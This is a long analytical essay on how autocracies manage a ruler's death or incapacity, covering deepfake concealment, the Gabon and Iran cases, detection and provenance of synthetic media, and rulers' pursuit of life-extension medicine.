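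A sealed letter would keep the secret about as well as an AI, but the AI could change its choice if the favourite died or joined a plot. Ministers would then have reason to try to influence that choice by giving the AI damaging reports about their rivals. The AI might also reveal its preference indirectly, for instance by repeatedly recommending the same man for difficult jobs, or its custodian might look up the name and sell it. A minister who learned that he was not the heir would no longer have a one in five chance of gaining power by waiting, so a coup while the ruler was still alive would become his better option.

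## Hiding a ruler's death or incapacity with synthetic media

If a ruler dies before his heir is ready, the people around him may try to keep the death secret until they have settled the succession. They need time to bring loyal troops into the capital, agree on an heir and arrest his rivals. Synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video made or altered with AI, could help them by making the ruler appear to be alive and giving orders.

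Synthetic media could also hide a stroke or dementia. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, backers stay loyal to a ruler they expect to live, so hiding the illness would keep them about as loyal as a recovery would, for as long as the secret lasts.

Courtiers hid rulers' deaths long before AI. Qin Shi Huang, China's first emperor, died in 210 BC while touring the provinces. According to the historian Sima Qian, only about nine people knew, including the chancellor, a few eunuchs and a younger son, Huhai. They kept the body in a closed carriage, sent in meals, approved petitions from inside and loaded carts with salted fish to cover the smell. They also forged an order telling the eldest son, Fusu, to kill himself. The general with him, Meng Tian, suspected a trick and urged him to ask for confirmation, but Fusu obeyed, and Huhai took the throne.

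The Ottoman sultan Suleiman died in September 1566 while his army was besieging Szigetvár in Hungary. His grand vizier hid the death for about seven weeks and sent out orders in Suleiman's name until Selim, the sultan's only surviving son, could reach the army. The heir was already clear, so the vizier's task was to keep the army in order while it had no sultan.

Hiding the death for a few weeks may be enough, because the extra danger to a regime comes mostly soon after the death. In Guinea, officers took power a week after Sékou Touré died. But the delay helps only if the insiders can agree on a successor, and the secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If ten people know, and each has a 1% chance per week of giving it away, the secret has about a 50% chance of lasting seven weeks and a 2% chance of lasting nine months. Synthetic media would not reduce the number of doctors,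 guards and relatives who know, and one or two technicians would have to know as well.

### Who has to believe that the ruler is alive

The public mostly knows a ruler from television. People expect to see him on national holidays and hear him at New Year, and they cannot ask him questions. A recorded speech is usually enough to convince them he is alive.

Provincial governors and commanders of border armies need more proof that the ruler is still in charge. The orders they receive have to come through the usual channel and sound like the ruler, and if one seems strange, they may ask for confirmation, as Meng Tian wanted to do. A cloned voice on a secure line would probably work best on these officials, who are used to hearing the ruler by telephone and seldom see him.

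The ministers, guard commanders and relatives who meet the ruler in person are the hardest to deceive, because they know how he walks and what he told them last week. They are also the people best placed to take power. The conspirators must either let them in on the secret or keep them away from him with an excuse such as an infection or a threat of assassination.

Deceiving everyone else can still help restrain insiders who know that the ruler is dead. A commander among them may stay in line if he thinks his troops believe the ruler is alive, since they might then refuse to follow him against the ruler.

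### Gabon's New Year video

Ali Bongo succeeded his father as president of Gabon in 2009. In October 2018 he fell ill at a conference in Riyadh, and his spokesman blamed fatigue. Officials later admitted that he had suffered bleeding, and in December the vice president said it had been a stroke. By then Bongo was recovering in Morocco, and the Constitutional Court had changed the constitution so that the vice president could chair cabinet meetings. The government released pictures and silent footage, but rumours of his death continued.

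At New Year, officials released a video address of about two minutes. Bongo sat stiffly, hardly blinked, barely moved his right arm, and slurred some words. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, said the video was a deepfake (a synthetic video of a real person).

Before dawn on 7 January 2019, soldiers took over the state radio station in Libreville, the capital. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said on air that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job, and he called on the population to rise up. Few did. Loyal forces retook the station within hours, killed two of the soldiers and captured Ondo Obiang.

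Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told the magazine Mother Jones that Bongo's speech and appearance in the video did not match other recordings of him, though he could not say for certain that it was fake. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, as MIT Technology Review reported in October 2019. The stroke is the simplest explanation for what viewers noticed, since strokes can stiffen a face, weaken an arm and slur speech. Finding no tampering does not prove that footage is genuine, but Bongo's return home showed that he was alive. He swore in a new government in Libreville that January and attended the independence celebrations in August.

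The evidence does not fully support the common claim that a suspected deepfake set off a coup in Gabon. Ondo Obiang complained that the address showed an unfit president, and a viewer who thought the video was genuine could have drawn the same conclusion. The claim of fakery probably added to the confusion, but nobody has shown that the soldiers would have stayed in barracks without it. A good fake that showed Bongo speaking fluently and moving both arms might have served the government better than the real recording.

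Bongo stayed in office until August 2023, when the commander of his Republican Guard, who could judge the president's health without a video, overthrew him after a disputed election.

### Iran's unseen Supreme Leader

Iran in 2026 is a longer test of whether a ruler can govern without being seen, although nobody has established that its leader is dead or unable to rule. American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, on 28 February, and the Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba to replace him on 8 March. Mojtaba Khamenei had rarely appeared in public and had never addressed an audience outside seminary classrooms, according to RFE/RL's *Mojtaba Khamenei Follows In Father's Footsteps As Iran's New Supreme Leader*. Most Iranians therefore had little idea of how he normally looked or spoke, which makes it harder to tell a fake from a genuine recording.

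The strikes also wounded him. Early accounts from inside Iran mentioned a broken foot and cuts to the face. In April, three people close to his inner circle told Reuters that his injuries were worse, including a disfigured face and serious damage to one or both legs, but that he was mentally sharp (Hafezi and McDowall, *Iran's supreme leader wounded, disfigured, sources say*).

The first sign of AI was a portrait of Mojtaba Khamenei that Iranian media and a new X account in his name published within days of his selection. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, examined the portrait, and Google's SynthID system detected the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in their output. Sardarizadeh then traced what seemed to be the original, a photograph several years old of Khamenei at a pro-government rally. Somebody had removed the crowd and changed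 the background, according to NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports*. The man in the picture was real, so this was closer to retouching than to simulation.

On 7 April, an X user posted a video of Mojtaba Khamenei walking into a military operations room and said Iran had published it. Payne (2026), in *Official Iranian Accounts Did NOT Publish Video Of Mojtaba Khamenei*, found no evidence that any official or closely linked account had done so. The lighting was unnatural, his features were blurred, and the picture glitched between frames. An automated detector rated the video 71.1% likely to be AI-generated.

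Later that month, Salem reported for CNN in *Iran's new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen* that Iranians had not seen or heard him for more than six weeks. Salem also reported that the regime had used AI-generated videos to show him delivering messages. If true, this would be the clearest case of a government simulating its own leader, but the claim needs stronger support than one sentence in a news article. The video that Payne checked shows how easily a viewer could mistake an outsider's fake for an official one.

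Mojtaba Khamenei stayed away from his father's funeral prayers on 5 July, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei Still Absent From Father's Funeral*. Aaj TV's *How the absence of Mojtaba Khamenei is becoming a liability for Iran* reports that more than 20 Iranians whom Reuters contacted over several weeks raised his absence as a worry. The historian Ali Ansari told Reuters that the arrangement was "not sustainable in the long run".

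#### The August clips and the question of his voice

In early August a Tehran newspaper, *Hamshahri*, explained why the authorities had not released even a sound recording of Mojtaba Khamenei. The echo of a room can help identify it, and hum from the electricity grid can date a recording and indicate which part of the grid supplies the room. Microphones leave traces, ventilation and generators make recognisable noise, and a speaker's breathing may reveal the state of his health. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran avoiding release of Mojtaba Khamenei audio fearing he may be located* lists these reasons. They are plausible, since Khamenei's father had just died in an air strike, but they would also be useful to officials if they had no recording to release.

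A few days later, on 8 August, the semi-official Mehr news agency posted a clip of Khamenei talking to several men. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) noted that Mehr did not say when or where it was filmed or who the men were. The clip lasted under 15 seconds and resembled a video from earlier in the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. Говорит Москва's *В Иране назвали опубликованное видео с Моджабой Хаменеи старым* reported that an Iranian source told the Russian agency TASS the clip was filmed before he became leader. A deputy head of the Basij, a volunteer militia, promised footage of him in the streets and with military commanders.

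On 24 August, Iranian media released footage of Mojtaba Khamenei judging a student's thesis. The Indian Express' *Iran’s Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei’s voice heard in new video* (2026) said this was apparently the first time the public had heard his voice since the war began, but noted that the footage was undated. According to a Reuters caption in Hafezi and McDowall's *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (2026), the footage came from an archive and showed him before he took office.

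Reports conflict on whether the regime had already released a recording of Mojtaba Khamenei's voice. Proto Thema's *Ηχητικό μήνυμα του Μοτζτάμπα Χαμενεΐ* (2026) and a post by Al Jazeera both described an audio message for the Persian New Year on 20 March. But according to NDTV's *Unseen, Unheard*, Reuters reported on 28 August that no photograph, video or audio message had come out since his appointment. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a message from him, because an old recording released in August is new to the public but is not a message from the leader. The March reports are harder to explain, but journalists may have mistaken a reading for a recording, since he also issued a written New Year message that day and newsreaders have read his statements aloud on television. Nobody has publicly confirmed that he recorded anything after 8 March.

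#### Who has met him

President Masoud Pezeshkian has given varying accounts of his access to Khamenei. State media reported that the two met for several hours in May. On 21 July Pezeshkian said their contacts were "increasing day by day", but in early August he said communication was very difficult. Shortly afterwards, state media announced that they had met in late July. Pezeshkian then spoke of a seven-hour meeting, and in September he said they had met twice in all and that Khamenei was completely healthy. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei* (2026) concludes that access has been a problem but that the president has not necessarily lost contact.

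The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that he had not met Khamenei in person since the appointment, but that the president, the speaker of parliament and others had. AzerNEWS's *Iran's foreign minister admits he has never met Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* reports that he gave security as the reason for withholding images and speeches. His admission is more credible than most official statements on the subject because it was mildly embarrassing. It also shows that a minister in charge of wartime negotiations can accept a leader's instructions for months without seeing him.

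In October an Iranian diplomat, Abdul Majid Hakeem Ilahi, went further than anyone else, saying that Khamenei had attended his father's funeral and sometimes joined street demonstrations at night, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mojtaba Khamenei is healthy, attended father’s funeral', says Iranian diplomat*. He also called Khamenei very healthy, citing friends who had met him. Joining crowds is hard to reconcile with security rules under which a sound recording is too dangerous.

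#### The November footage and the position in December

On 22 November, Iranian media released a video of the Assembly of Experts announcing Mojtaba Khamenei's selection in March. According to Head Topics' *انتخاب مجتبی خامنهای به عنوان سومین رهبر جمهوری اسلامی*, the video came from a forthcoming documentary, and Telegram channels matched the room to a conference centre in Qom. Official figures put attendance at 59 of the Assembly's 88 members, with 49 voting for him.

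Azarmehr (2026) disputes the footage in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, a commentary from the Middle East Forum, a think tank that opposes the Iranian government. Azarmehr counts only about 30 clerics in the room and notes that one member had said the meeting was at a mosque. Three senior clerics on the platform hardly move, and Azarmehr suggests that AI may have generated them. The commentary offers no forensic analysis, and elderly men sitting still for a few seconds are weak evidence. Another Assembly member has said that officials collected votes by taking sealed envelopes to members individually, which might account for some of the empty chairs. Even a genuine film of the vote would show only that the Assembly chose Khamenei in March and would not be evidence of his condition in November.

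By early December, more than nine months into the war, he had still not appeared, and Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reported no new photograph or recording. The Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential clerical body, had just declared him a marja, a religious authority whose rulings Shiites may follow. His written messages continued, including one to the Basij on 26 November.

Those messages are legally useful to the people around him. Decisions of the Supreme National Security Council take effect only when the Supreme Leader confirms them, Outlook India explains, and the constitution provides for a temporary council if the Assembly finds him incapable. Nobody has started that procedure. Reinhard Schulze, a German scholar of Islam, thinks that six men, mostly from the Revolutionary Guards and security services, make the main decisions and use Khamenei's authority to legitimise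 them. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul* (2026) reports that he presents this as an assessment of informal power, not as proof that a six-man body exists. Insiders told Reuters that Khamenei still makes the final decision on every important issue. Both accounts fit the public evidence, as does the possibility that Khamenei is alive and in hiding but only partly in charge.

The regime has meanwhile fought a war and kept its chain of command while relying mainly on written statements. It has not needed a convincing synthetic video to do this, whatever Khamenei's condition. A Basij member in Qom told Reuters that the lack of even a photograph was hurting morale, but he also believed that Khamenei was making the decisions.

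### What footage proves when fakes are cheap

An official who cannot meet his ruler has to judge from what the regime releases. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that the ruler is alive and fit. A regime with a fit ruler would release good footage 80% of the time, and would otherwise hold it back for reasons such as security. How much the official should learn depends on how likely a regime that was hiding a death would be to release footage just as good:

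| Chance that a regime hiding a death releases equally good footage | Belief that the ruler is fit after seeing footage | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 32% |
| 40% | 82% | 44% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

When video is nearly impossible to fake, a single recording almost proves that the ruler is alive, and a long silence strongly suggests that he is dead or incapacitated. An official can learn nothing from either once fakes are easy to make. Easy fakery therefore helps a regime whose ruler has died, even if it never releases a fake, because his silence becomes less suspicious. It hurts a regime whose ruler is alive but unable to appear in person, because real recordings of him no longer reassure anyone.

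Once people know that fakes exist, anyone can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a related effect that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. In Gabon, this effect helped the president's opponents, and in Iran people would similarly doubt a real speech by Khamenei.

A ruler in hiding could use voice cloning honestly, by writing a message himself and having the cloned voice read it. The file would contain no echo, hum or breathing for an enemy to analyse. But if anyone identified the voice as synthetic, many people would take it as evidence that he was dead.

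### Detection and provenance

Most people cannot reliably tell fakes from real recordings. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would score 50%. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a voice clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Someone who has worked with a ruler for twenty years should do better than these volunteers, but an ordinary television viewer may not. The tools have also improved since these tests.

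Deepfake detection software performs better in the laboratory than on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older tests. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

False alarms would matter as much as missed fakes. If a detector wrongly flags one genuine video in ten, and its errors are independent, a healthy ruler who releases ten videos has a 65% chance of having at least one flagged, and his opponents need only publish that result. The 71.1% score for the operations room video is similar evidence, suggestive but too weak to settle a dispute between factions. Payne's search for an official source was probably more informative, and an older photograph revealed how somebody had altered Khamenei's portrait.

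The SynthID watermark was clear evidence of AI use in that case because the editor had used a Google tool. A missing watermark would have been weak evidence against it, since a government can use software that does not add one.

Another approach is to document real recordings using provenance standards. Under the main one, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. This helps only if the signing system is secure and someone checks the record. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that should not have qualified. The following month, the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers that the video was not real.

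Authentication is harder in an autocracy because the government may control the camera, the signing key and the broadcaster. A valid signature would then show only that the government vouches for the video. A recording by a foreign journalist or a visiting head of state would be stronger evidence, as would a public appearance, which is how Bongo ended the rumours of his death.

### How long someone could fake a live conversation

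A live conversation is harder to fake than a speech because the other person can ask anything. The most practical method may be to have an aide who knows the ruler's business do the talking while software gives him the ruler's face and voice. This avoids relying on an AI model to imitate the ruler's answers, which is likely to be least reliable in new situations.

Criminals and impostors have shown part of what synthetic media can do. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of his colleagues. Police thought the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so he would have had little real conversation with them. Later that year, the American senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller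 held a real conversation, but Cardin grew suspicious when the questions seemed out of character. In 2025, an impostor used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers by text and voice message, avoiding live questions.

Short calls to people who seldom speak to the ruler could therefore probably succeed already, but the cumulative risk of exposure grows with each call. If each call carries a 3% chance of exposure and the ruler normally makes 20 a week, the deception has a 54% chance of surviving the first week and a 9% chance of surviving four. The aides could prolong it by making fewer calls and citing security, as long as officials accepted the excuse. A reasonable guess is that they could deceive distant officials for days or a few weeks and the public for months. They could not deceive a colleague who insisted on meeting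 in person, and refusing the meeting would give him reason to be suspicious.

When the death becomes known, people will also ask when it happened. Rivals can then challenge every order issued after that date, including the one that named the heir. Rebels rose against Huhai barely a year into his reign, and according to Sima Qian they did so in the name of Fusu, the brother who had died because of the forged order.

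## Rulers' search for longer life

Aides who hide a ruler's death can postpone the succession by a few weeks. Life extension, meaning medicine that slows or reverses ageing to lengthen life beyond its present limits, could postpone it by years without anyone having to impersonate the ruler. It could also keep his backers loyal, because they have more to gain from a ruler they expect to live. Rulers have looked for such medicine for more than two thousand years, and several probably died from the treatments they took.

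### Elixirs and longevity institutes

The emperor Qin Shi Huang spent much of his last decade trying to avoid death. According to Sima Qian, he sent a magician named Xu Fu to sea with several thousand boys and girls to look for islands where immortals lived. Xu Fu never brought him an elixir, and the emperor died at 49. Sima Qian mentions only an illness, though popular accounts attribute the death to mercury pills.

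The evidence of poisoning is better for the Tang dynasty, which ruled China from 618 to 907. Court alchemists made elixirs from cinnabar (an ore of mercury) and compounds of lead and arsenic, and Chinese histories link these elixirs to the deaths of four emperors in the ninth century alone. Xianzong became so violent while taking them that his eunuchs feared for their lives, and one of them apparently murdered him in 820. His son Muzong executed the alchemist responsible, but later took elixirs himself and died in his twenties. Wuzong lost the ability to speak before he died in 846, and the palace eunuchs chose his uncle to succeed him. The uncle executed Wuzong's Daoist adviser, but he also took an elixir and died thirteen years after Wuzong.

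These emperors probably hastened the successions they were trying to delay. They took elixirs that had killed their relatives, perhaps because an alchemist could blame his predecessor's recipe, and one who promised nothing would have lost his place at court.

In the 1930s the Soviet physiologist Alexander Bogomolets argued that people could live to 150. He made a serum by injecting animals with human spleen and bone marrow cells and collecting the antibodies they produced. He believed small doses would stimulate the body's connective tissue and slow ageing. Stalin's government backed his institute and gave him a Stalin Prize. Soviet doctors used the serum on wounded soldiers, but nobody showed that it lengthened life. Bogomolets died in 1946 at 65, and according to a popular but unconfirmed story, Stalin complained that Bogomolets had fooled everyone. Stalin died after a stroke in 1953, at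 74.

Kim Il Sung had an institute dedicated to prolonging his life. Kim So-yeon, a doctor who said she had worked on his health before defecting in 1992, told CNN that he wanted to live to 100. By her account, he received blood transfusions from people in their twenties, who ate a special diet beforehand, and his doctors arranged for children to make him laugh. He died at 82, which was old for a North Korean of his generation, but good food and the country's best doctors would be enough to explain that.

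Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania until he was executed by firing squad in 1989, aged 71. His government used Gerovital, an anti-ageing injection based on the anaesthetic procaine, to attract foreign patients who paid in hard currency. The doctor Ana Aslan had developed it in the 1950s, before he came to power. In 1977 American researchers reviewed 285 publications covering more than 100,000 patients and found no convincing evidence that procaine treated ageing or its diseases, though it might relieve depression.

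### An overheard conversation in Beijing

On 3 September 2025, just before a military parade in Beijing, a state television broadcast picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing how long people might live. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’*, Putin's interpreter said that doctors would be able to transplant organs continuously, and people could get younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that there was a chance of living to 150 this century.

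Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* gives a more cautious version of Xi's remark, in which he cited forecasts that some people born this century might reach 150, which would exclude both presidents. Reuters deleted its footage after China's state broadcaster withdrew permission to use it.

Putin told reporters afterwards that modern medicine, including organ transplants, gave people reason to expect much longer lives. İnternet Haber's *Rusya’dan yaşlanma karşıtı aşı hamlesi* quotes him telling an AI conference that reaching 150 was likely but, as with money, would never be enough.

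### Russia's state programme

By the time of that conversation, Russia had a national project called New Health Preservation Technologies, which Putin had requested in early 2024 and the government launched in 2025. Meduza's *Who wants to live forever* (2024) reports that officials said the project would save 175,000 lives by 2030. In June 2024 the Health Ministry wrote to leading research institutes asking for quick proposals, according to RFE/RL (2024).

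The physicist Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, may have been one of the main people behind the project. He is a close friend of Putin and informally advises him on science. In Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026), a source close to the Kremlin attributes the project to "an obsession amplified by lobbying". Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist who is reportedly Putin's eldest daughter, helps lead the state's genetics research. According to the Israeli news site ynet, she described a two-stage plan in October 2026. People would first reach what she considers the body's natural potential of 85 to 90 years through healthy habits and regular check-ups, and scientists would then try to "cheat God or nature".

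Another scientist around Putin, the gerontologist Vladimir Khavinson, said in interviews that he was trying to prolong Putin's life to spare Russia a crisis. That is the clearest statement by anyone involved that the research was about succession. iDNES.cz's *Od miniprasat a tisku orgánů až po kryoterapii* reports that Khavinson promoted treatments made from calf tissue and died in 2024 at 77.

#### A budget far below $26 billion

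The $26 billion budget that news reports often give for this programme also covers a second project, Long and Active Life. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjällä yritetään luoda rokotetta ikääntymistä vastaan* explains that this second project mostly pays for ordinary health care. The Moscow Times' *Russia Develops ‘Anti-Aging Vaccine’ Targeting Cellular Aging* (2026) attributes the full sum, more than 2 trillion roubles ($26.4 billion), to this programme alone.

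The Finance Ministry's figures are much smaller. Its *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (2025) shows that the draft federal budget gives New Health Preservation Technologies 5.2 billion roubles in 2026, 6.1 billion in 2027 and 6.5 billion in 2028. At the exchange rate implied by the $26.4 billion figure, the 2026 sum is about $70 million. In the same year, Long and Active Life gets 274 billion roubles and national defence gets nearly 13 trillion, about 2,500 times as much as New Health Preservation Technologies. The government had spent 78.5% of that project's 2026 money by 1 November, according to ПРАЙМ's *Расходы бюджета на реализацию нацпроектов исполнены почти на 75%* (2026).

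Only part of this money goes to research on ageing. According to an official summary, one of the project's five branches covers longevity, and it is supposed to deliver five technologies against ageing and seven cell-based products. Most of the project's targets concern making more drugs and medical devices in Russia. Some research has other funding, so nobody outside the government can be sure of the total. The US Treasury said in 2022 that Vorontsova's genetics programmes had received billions of dollars from the Kremlin. The disclosed grants are small. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimates that the Russian Science Foundation has spent at least €1.8 million on ageing research since 2021, up from €215,000 in the previous five years.

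#### What it has produced

Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova announced the first year's results in March 2026. Clinical trials had started for 14 drugs and 23 devices, according to PharmEco's *Golikova*. The drugs she described included a vaccine against birch pollen allergy, a cancer treatment and a painkiller, none of which targets ageing itself.

The project's best-known anti-ageing product is still in development. In April 2026 a deputy science minister, Denis Sekirinsky, announced a gene therapy that would block RAGE, a receptor on cells that he said triggers ageing. Golikova has promised production of an anti-ageing drug between 2028 and 2030, yet human trials had not begun by May, according to Pulse's *Putin launches ambitious anti-ageing vaccine project as Russia targets longer human lifespan*. RAGE contributes to inflammation, but it is only one of many things that change with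 age. An American company tested a RAGE-blocking pill on about 800 people with Alzheimer's disease and reported in 2018 that it had not slowed their decline.

Russian scientists also hope to replace human organs by 2030, either by printing them from living cells or growing them in miniature pigs. So far they claim to have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland, according to The News' *Inside Putin’s $26bn quest for longevity* (2026). Kyiv Post puts earlier state investment in printing organs at 57 million roubles, or about $633,000. In November 2026 the Kurchatov Institute and a surgical centre announced a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Kovalchuk said the institute had more than 7,000 monkeys and was studying the organs of animals aged 18 to over 30.

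Alexander Ostrovsky, who pioneered organ printing in Russia and left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, points out that the work has produced few peer-reviewed papers. He suspects that the scientists tell Putin what he wants to hear to keep their funding. The Tang alchemists had the same incentive to please their emperors. Ostrovsky may have a grievance, since he is an exile whose former company now works with the government, but the lack of papers is easy to check.

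### Why curing one disease adds so few years

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adults' death rates rise exponentially with age. They double roughly every eight years, so if a man's yearly risk of death is m, his risk t years later is:

m × 2^(t/8)

Suppose a man of 73, about the age of Putin and Xi, has a 3% risk of dying this year. His risk will be about 6% at 81 and 12% at 89. On average, he has 13.1 years left.

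If a cure for all cancers removed a quarter of his risk at every age, he would gain only about two years, because his risk of dying from heart disease, stroke, dementia and infection would go on doubling. Slowing ageing changes the doubling itself:

| | Average years left at 73 | Average years left at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| A quarter of all deaths prevented | 15.2 | 47.5 |
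| Death rate doubles every 16 years instead of 8 | 17.5 | 73.6 |

A drug that halved the speed of ageing would add about 29 years to the life of a man of 35. It would add just over four for a man of 73, because he has already accumulated most of the damage and the drug would only slow further damage. An old ruler therefore needs a treatment that reverses ageing. If one cut the 73-year-old's risk of death to that of a man of 57, he could expect to live nearly 25 more years.

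Even that would leave him far short of 150. If his death rate stopped rising and stayed at 3% a year, he would have only a 10% chance of living another 77 years. These figures are rough, because a ruler with excellent doctors may start from a lower risk and the pattern is less certain at extreme ages. But better care alone would not change the general result.

### New organs in an old body

Putin's idea of continuous transplants treats the body as a set of replaceable parts. If perfect new hearts, lungs, livers and kidneys removed 40% of a 73-year-old man's risk of death, he would gain just under four years by the same calculation. His arteries, muscles, bones and immune system would keep aging.

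A ruler's brain would keep ageing even if surgeons replaced his other organs. The share of people with dementia roughly doubles with every five years of age after 65, and surgeons cannot replace a brain without replacing the person. Some researchers hope to replace brain tissue a little at a time, so that new cells take over functions before the old ones fail, but nobody has done this across a human brain. If the ruler's judgement failed while his body stayed healthy, he might cause the crisis his backers feared.

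Transplant surgery is riskier for old people, and most recipients must take drugs that suppress the immune system, which makes infections and some cancers more likely. A transplanted heart lasts about a dozen years on average, so a ruler who relied on transplants would need repeated operations as he became less able to survive them.

Pigs could at least relieve the shortage of organs. Scientists edit a pig's genes so that the human immune system is less likely to reject its kidneys. Tim Andrews, an American, lived with a gene-edited pig kidney for 271 days, then a record, before doctors removed it in October 2025. By then American regulators had allowed two larger trials, one that may grow to 50 patients and another with 33. These trials are for people whose kidneys have failed, so their success would not show that replacing healthy organs prolongs life.

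### Treatments for ageing in human trials

Partial cellular reprogramming comes closest to reversing ageing. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA help determine which genes are active, and the pattern of these marks becomes disordered with age. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins could return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state. Partial reprogramming uses some of these proteins briefly to restore a younger pattern without erasing the cell's identity as, say, a nerve cell, but too much reprogramming can cause tumours.

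In a 2024 experiment, very old mice given genes for three of the proteins lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. This more than doubled their remaining life, but the gain was only about ten weeks, and treatments that work in mice often fail in people. In January 2026, American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, in which doctors inject the treatment into one eye of people with optic nerve damage.

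Other researchers are testing drugs. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, lengthens the lives of mice even when treatment starts late. Senolytics are drugs that kill worn-out cells that have stopped dividing and inflame their neighbours. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug. A phase 1 trial mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the benefit in many more people:

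| Treatment | Trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reprogramming of the eye | Phase 1, fewer than 20 people planned | Cleared to start in January 2026, mainly to test safety |
| Rapamycin once a week | 114 people finished 48 weeks | No significant change in abdominal fat, the main measure, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue |
| RTB101, which acts on the same pathway as rapamycin | Phase 3, about 1,000 people aged 65 or more | Did not reduce respiratory illness |
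| UBX0101, a senolytic | Phase 2, 183 people with arthritic knees | No better than a placebo |
| Metformin | 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 planned for about six years | Organisers spent most of a decade seeking money |

None of the completed trials showed that people aged more slowly, and none was large or long enough to show whether they lived longer. An elderly ruler might benefit more from drugs for ordinary diseases. In a trial of 17,604 overweight people with heart disease, those who took the weight-loss drug semaglutide were 19% less likely to die over about three years. If his risk of dying were 19% lower for the rest of his life, the man of 73 would live about a year and a half longer on average.

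### What AI could speed up

Leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CBS in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life. All three have commercial reasons to be optimistic, though Amodei's essay also discusses what would slow AI down.

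AI is already useful in the laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro used a language model to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins and reported that cells given the new versions showed more than 50 times as much activity in genes that mark reprogramming. This figure comes from the companies themselves, and the result is little evidence of whether a treated person would live longer.

There is less evidence from patients. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is the best-known example of AI both suggesting the biological target and designing the molecule. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems.

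A 2024 analysis of drugs discovered with AI found that 21 of 24 had passed phase 1, better than the usual rate, and four of ten had passed phase 2, which is about normal. The samples are small, but AI so far seems to be better at designing safe molecules than at working out which biological changes will help patients, the skill that ageing research needs more.

#### The wait for human trials

Suppose an anti-ageing drug would normally take 12 years to develop, four in the laboratory and eight in trials and review. If AI cut the laboratory time to zero, the drug would still take eight years. The man of 73 would then have a 71% chance of living to see it, up from 53%, which is a real benefit but much smaller than the forecasts imply.

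Trials of anti-ageing drugs take a long time because deaths accumulate slowly. A drug that halved the speed of ageing in men of 73 would be far better than any now known, yet it would reduce the share who died over five years only from about 17.1% to 15.4%. A trial would need roughly 15,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a marker that showed within months whether a treatment had slowed ageing. The leading candidates, epigenetic clocks, estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. They predict deaths across a population fairly well, but different clocks can give different ages for the same person. Nobody has yet shown that a drug that lowers a clock's estimate also makes people live longer, and a drug might change the marks without repairing the damage from ageing. Proving the link would take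 long trials, though AI could help by finding better markers in records that hospitals already hold.

Amodei replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that AI would produce better ones. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which reached the public within a year. This is a fair point about powerful drugs, but COVID-19 was spreading fast enough for researchers to count infections within months, while a trial of whether a drug extends life has to wait for healthy volunteers to die. Reprogramming might produce a drug that visibly made old people younger, which would need a smaller trial.

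A ruler could also take a drug before anyone had finished testing it, much as some Tang emperors took untested elixirs to prolong their lives. He could order trials on prisoners or soldiers, or try the treatment himself. Either way he would get it sooner, but a gene therapy is hard to undo, and any tumours it caused might not appear for years.

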